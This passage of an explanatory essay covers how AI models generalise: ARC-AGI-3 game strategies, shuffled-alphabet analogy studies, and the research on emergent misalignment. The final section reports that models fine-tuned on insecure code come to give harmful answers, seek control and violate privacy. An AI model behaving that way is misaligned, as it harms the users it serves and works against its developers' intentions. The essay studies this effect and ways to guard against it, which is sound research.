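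When the rule stayed fixed, scores rose by 6.2 points on average, and DeepSeek's rose by 14.7. GPT-6 Sol's score hardly moved. Sol still missed more than a third of the possible score, so holding on to an outdated rule can't be its main problem here. Normally, the agent can look back at the cases it made up but not at the incidents it has already handled. When Wang and colleagues left the handled incidents in view, the average rose more, by 9.4 points. The models were evidently better at using evidence than at deciding what evidence to collect.

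### How GPT-6 Astra avoided the same mistakes

GPT-6 Astra finished the ARC-AGI-3 games four months after ARC Prize's analysis of the replays. According to ARC Prize, it kept notes in its own compact, algebra-like shorthand, recording where objects were, how the controls affected them and which moves should come next. The notes consisted largely of plans of a kind Opus 4.7 had never written down, such as "turn the container, then dip it".

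In a separate run where Astra could write and execute code, it wrote a program for navigating the maze in tu93, then added others for combat and moving patrols as it met them. Another program compared Astra's predictions with what happened in the game. This comparison could show that Astra's model of the game was wrong, which a test can't do if its result fits both the guess and the true rule.

Software can also make a model test its guesses. Zeng and colleagues built a harness that requires a model to check its program for each game against every move so far. With this harness, and with reruns of the games where it scored lowest, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 95.4%. So a model that fails to test its guesses may still be able to revise them when it is forced to look at the mismatch.

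By late 2026, the best models rarely show this failure in games with fixed rules. Models seem to show it more when the rules change, but those results come from GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, not Astra. A game also shows the result of every move on the screen, whereas AdaExploreBench makes the agent decide which of many measurements to vary. Nobody yet knows whether checking predictions, as Astra does, would be enough on AdaExploreBench.

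### Familiar patterns and altered alphabets

When GPT-5.5 mistook ls20 for Breakout, it was following a pattern from its training. Any useful prior includes a preference for familiar patterns. GPT-4o, for example, does better on Caesar ciphers than on equally simple but rarer ciphers. This preference becomes a fault when it outweighs clear evidence in the prompt. Researchers have studied this mostly with letter-string analogies, which Douglas Hofstadter proposed in the 1980s. In a typical one, the solver is told that abc becomes abd and must work out what ijk should become.

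In 2023, Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or beat people on these and several other kinds of analogy. Damian Hodel and Jevin West replied in *Response* (2023) with a shuffled alphabet, to make the same relation look unfamiliar. Suppose the prompt gives an alphabet that begins xylkwbfztnj. If xylk becomes xylw, then bfzt should become bfzn, because n follows t in this alphabet. A model that uses the ordinary alphabet will answer bfzu. Hodel and West also made the task harder by using jumps of two letters, so that xylk becomes xylb and bfzt becomes bfzj. GPT-3 did much worse on these versions.

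Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then compared GPT models with 136 people, using shuffled alphabets and alphabets made of symbols. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) gives the overall averages as 75.3% for people, 48.8% for GPT-3 and 45.2% for GPT-4. A model might fail such a task simply because it can't follow the new alphabet, so Lewis and Mitchell also tested the models on just naming the next letter in an altered alphabet. *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the models were generally good at this.

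Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that the failures came from difficulty with counting. They argued that a model has to convert each letter into its position in the shuffled alphabet, and that language models of the time were bad at counting items in a list. When they let GPT-4 run code, it used the code to look up positions and did about as well as people, though nobody had told it to use code this way or that positions mattered.

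This is good evidence that GPT-4 could find the relation, but some of the improvement may come from reasoning rather than code. The version with code usually reasoned at length before answering, whereas the version without code had to give only its answer. The code version also attempted only 120 problems. Difficulty with counting seems to explain errors on jumps of two better than errors on jumps of one, where the model only has to find a letter in the list and read the next one. It could do this in Lewis and Mitchell's check.

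Webb and colleagues found that 46% of GPT-4's errors followed a different rule that also fitted the example, compared with 39% of people's errors in Lewis and Mitchell's study.

Newer models make the dispute about GPT-4 less important. *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (Long, Xu and Parhi, 2026) reports results for five models, each given 1,200 problems from Webb and colleagues' test.

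| Model | Jumps of one | Jumps of two |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

People scored 51.5% on jumps of two in the earlier study. Four of the five models did better, and GPT-5.4 scored almost perfectly, so an altered alphabet is not a general barrier to language models.

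Long and colleagues did not test any model on the same problems in the ordinary alphabet, so the low scores might come from the kind of problem rather than the strange alphabet. This includes GLM-5.3's 29.5%, which looks like the old failure. Qwen's results suggest that the kind of problem matters. On jumps of two, it repaired a sequence with one wrong letter only 3% of the time, but averaged about 75% on the other five kinds of problem.

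Beger and colleagues tested whether GPT-5.2's performance on ARC puzzles depends on the symbols used for colours. They gave it the public evaluation puzzles twice, once with the usual digits and once with arbitrary symbols, such as "!" for 0 and "?" for 1, which left the relations in the grids unchanged. Over two runs, the average score fell from 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2. The researchers think that training on ARC puzzles has fitted the model to the usual digits. Digits might also be easier for a language model to process in long tables. Testing a third code, such as letters, would help to separate the two explanations.

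GPT-5.2 is about a year old. The later GPT-5.4 did very well on altered alphabets, so the bias toward familiar patterns is now weak in at least one strong model on one kind of task. Nobody has repeated the symbol test on ARC puzzles with the best models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

### When a narrow lesson spreads too widely

A learner can also generalise far too broadly. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a narrow dataset of an assistant answering coding requests with insecure code. Afterwards, the model also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, where "misaligned" means acting against what developers and users want.

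*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that the broad change largely disappeared when altered prompts presented the same vulnerable code as material for a security course, which shows that the code itself was not the cause. The model learned to write the same flawed programs in both cases, but they suggested an assistant that was harming its users only when the prompts did not mention the course.

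This is the problem of the unsettled rule again, now in training instead of in a prompt. The dataset fits several rules:

| Rule | Request for code | Medical question |
|---|---|---|
| Write insecure code, and otherwise be helpful | Insecure code | Helpful answer |
| Give people answers that harm them | Insecure code | Harmful answer |
| Answer as a careless expert would | Insecure code | Careless answer |

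The training examples test the rules only in the column for code, where all three agree. Adding another thousand insecure programs would not change the relative odds of the rules, so the model's behaviour in the other column depends on its existing bias. Nothing in the examples limits the lesson to code, though a developer may assume that it applies only there.

The bias often seems to favour broader rules. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) describes work which found that broad misalignment is easier to produce than misalignment confined to the training task. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules but found no strong example of a run that learned the narrow task just as well with less broad misalignment. The misalignment varied across test questions, and the model's internal activations on a question before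 fine-tuning could predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. So the starting model, as well as the new data, helps determine where the training generalises.

One explanation treats fine-tuning as inference about the author of the examples. If the examples show someone competently giving bad answers, the model changes its estimate of who wrote them, and that estimate affects its answers on every topic. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports, consistent with this account, that spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects made the broad misalignment worse. A Bayesian learner that favours short rules would behave the same way, because a rule that limits the harm to certain subjects gets longer with each subject it lists, while "be harmful" stays short.

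Another explanation is that the broad change is a by-product of how training adjusts weights. Some of the adjustments that make the model write insecure code also change its unrelated behaviour, whether or not that change makes sense as a conclusion about the code's author. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and found that it appeared late, after the model had nearly finished learning the narrow task. This timing seems to fit the by-product explanation better, because by then the model should have had little left to learn about the author from further insecure programs.

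Schreiber and Goldstein also fine-tuned 12 open models with 8 to 671 billion weights. Only two showed the effect consistently across repeated training runs, and larger models were more susceptible. Early stopping is an easy precaution, but when Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned on medical data instead, it prevented the spread to untruthful answers in only 67% of cases.

The type of bad data also affects how a model misbehaves. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that insecure code tends to produce models that seek control and violate privacy, while wrong advice produces models that recommend harmful things. It describes the cause as unresolved because researchers have tested the rival explanations on different models and datasets. The evidence here comes from GPT-4o and open models, so it doesn't show how the strongest models of late 2026 would respond to the same training. However,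 the link with model size gives little reason to assume they would be immune.

The same uncertainty affects anyone who teaches a model behaviour from a few examples. Suppose a shop fine-tunes an assistant on fifty conversations in which it refuses a refund because the customer asked too late. The examples fit "refuse refunds after thirty days", but they also fit "refuse refunds" and "be unhelpful to customers", and fifty more late requests would still fit all three rules.

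Examples on which the rules disagree would help distinguish them. The shop could add a request made after ten days, which the assistant grants, and a question about delivery, which it answers politely. These examples serve the same purpose as Winston's near misses. If an unhelpful assistant would give a polite answer half the time, ten such answers favour the intended rule over "be unhelpful to customers" by about 1,000 to 1. They still can't exclude "be unhelpful except about delivery", so the shop should also test the assistant on subjects missing from its examples.
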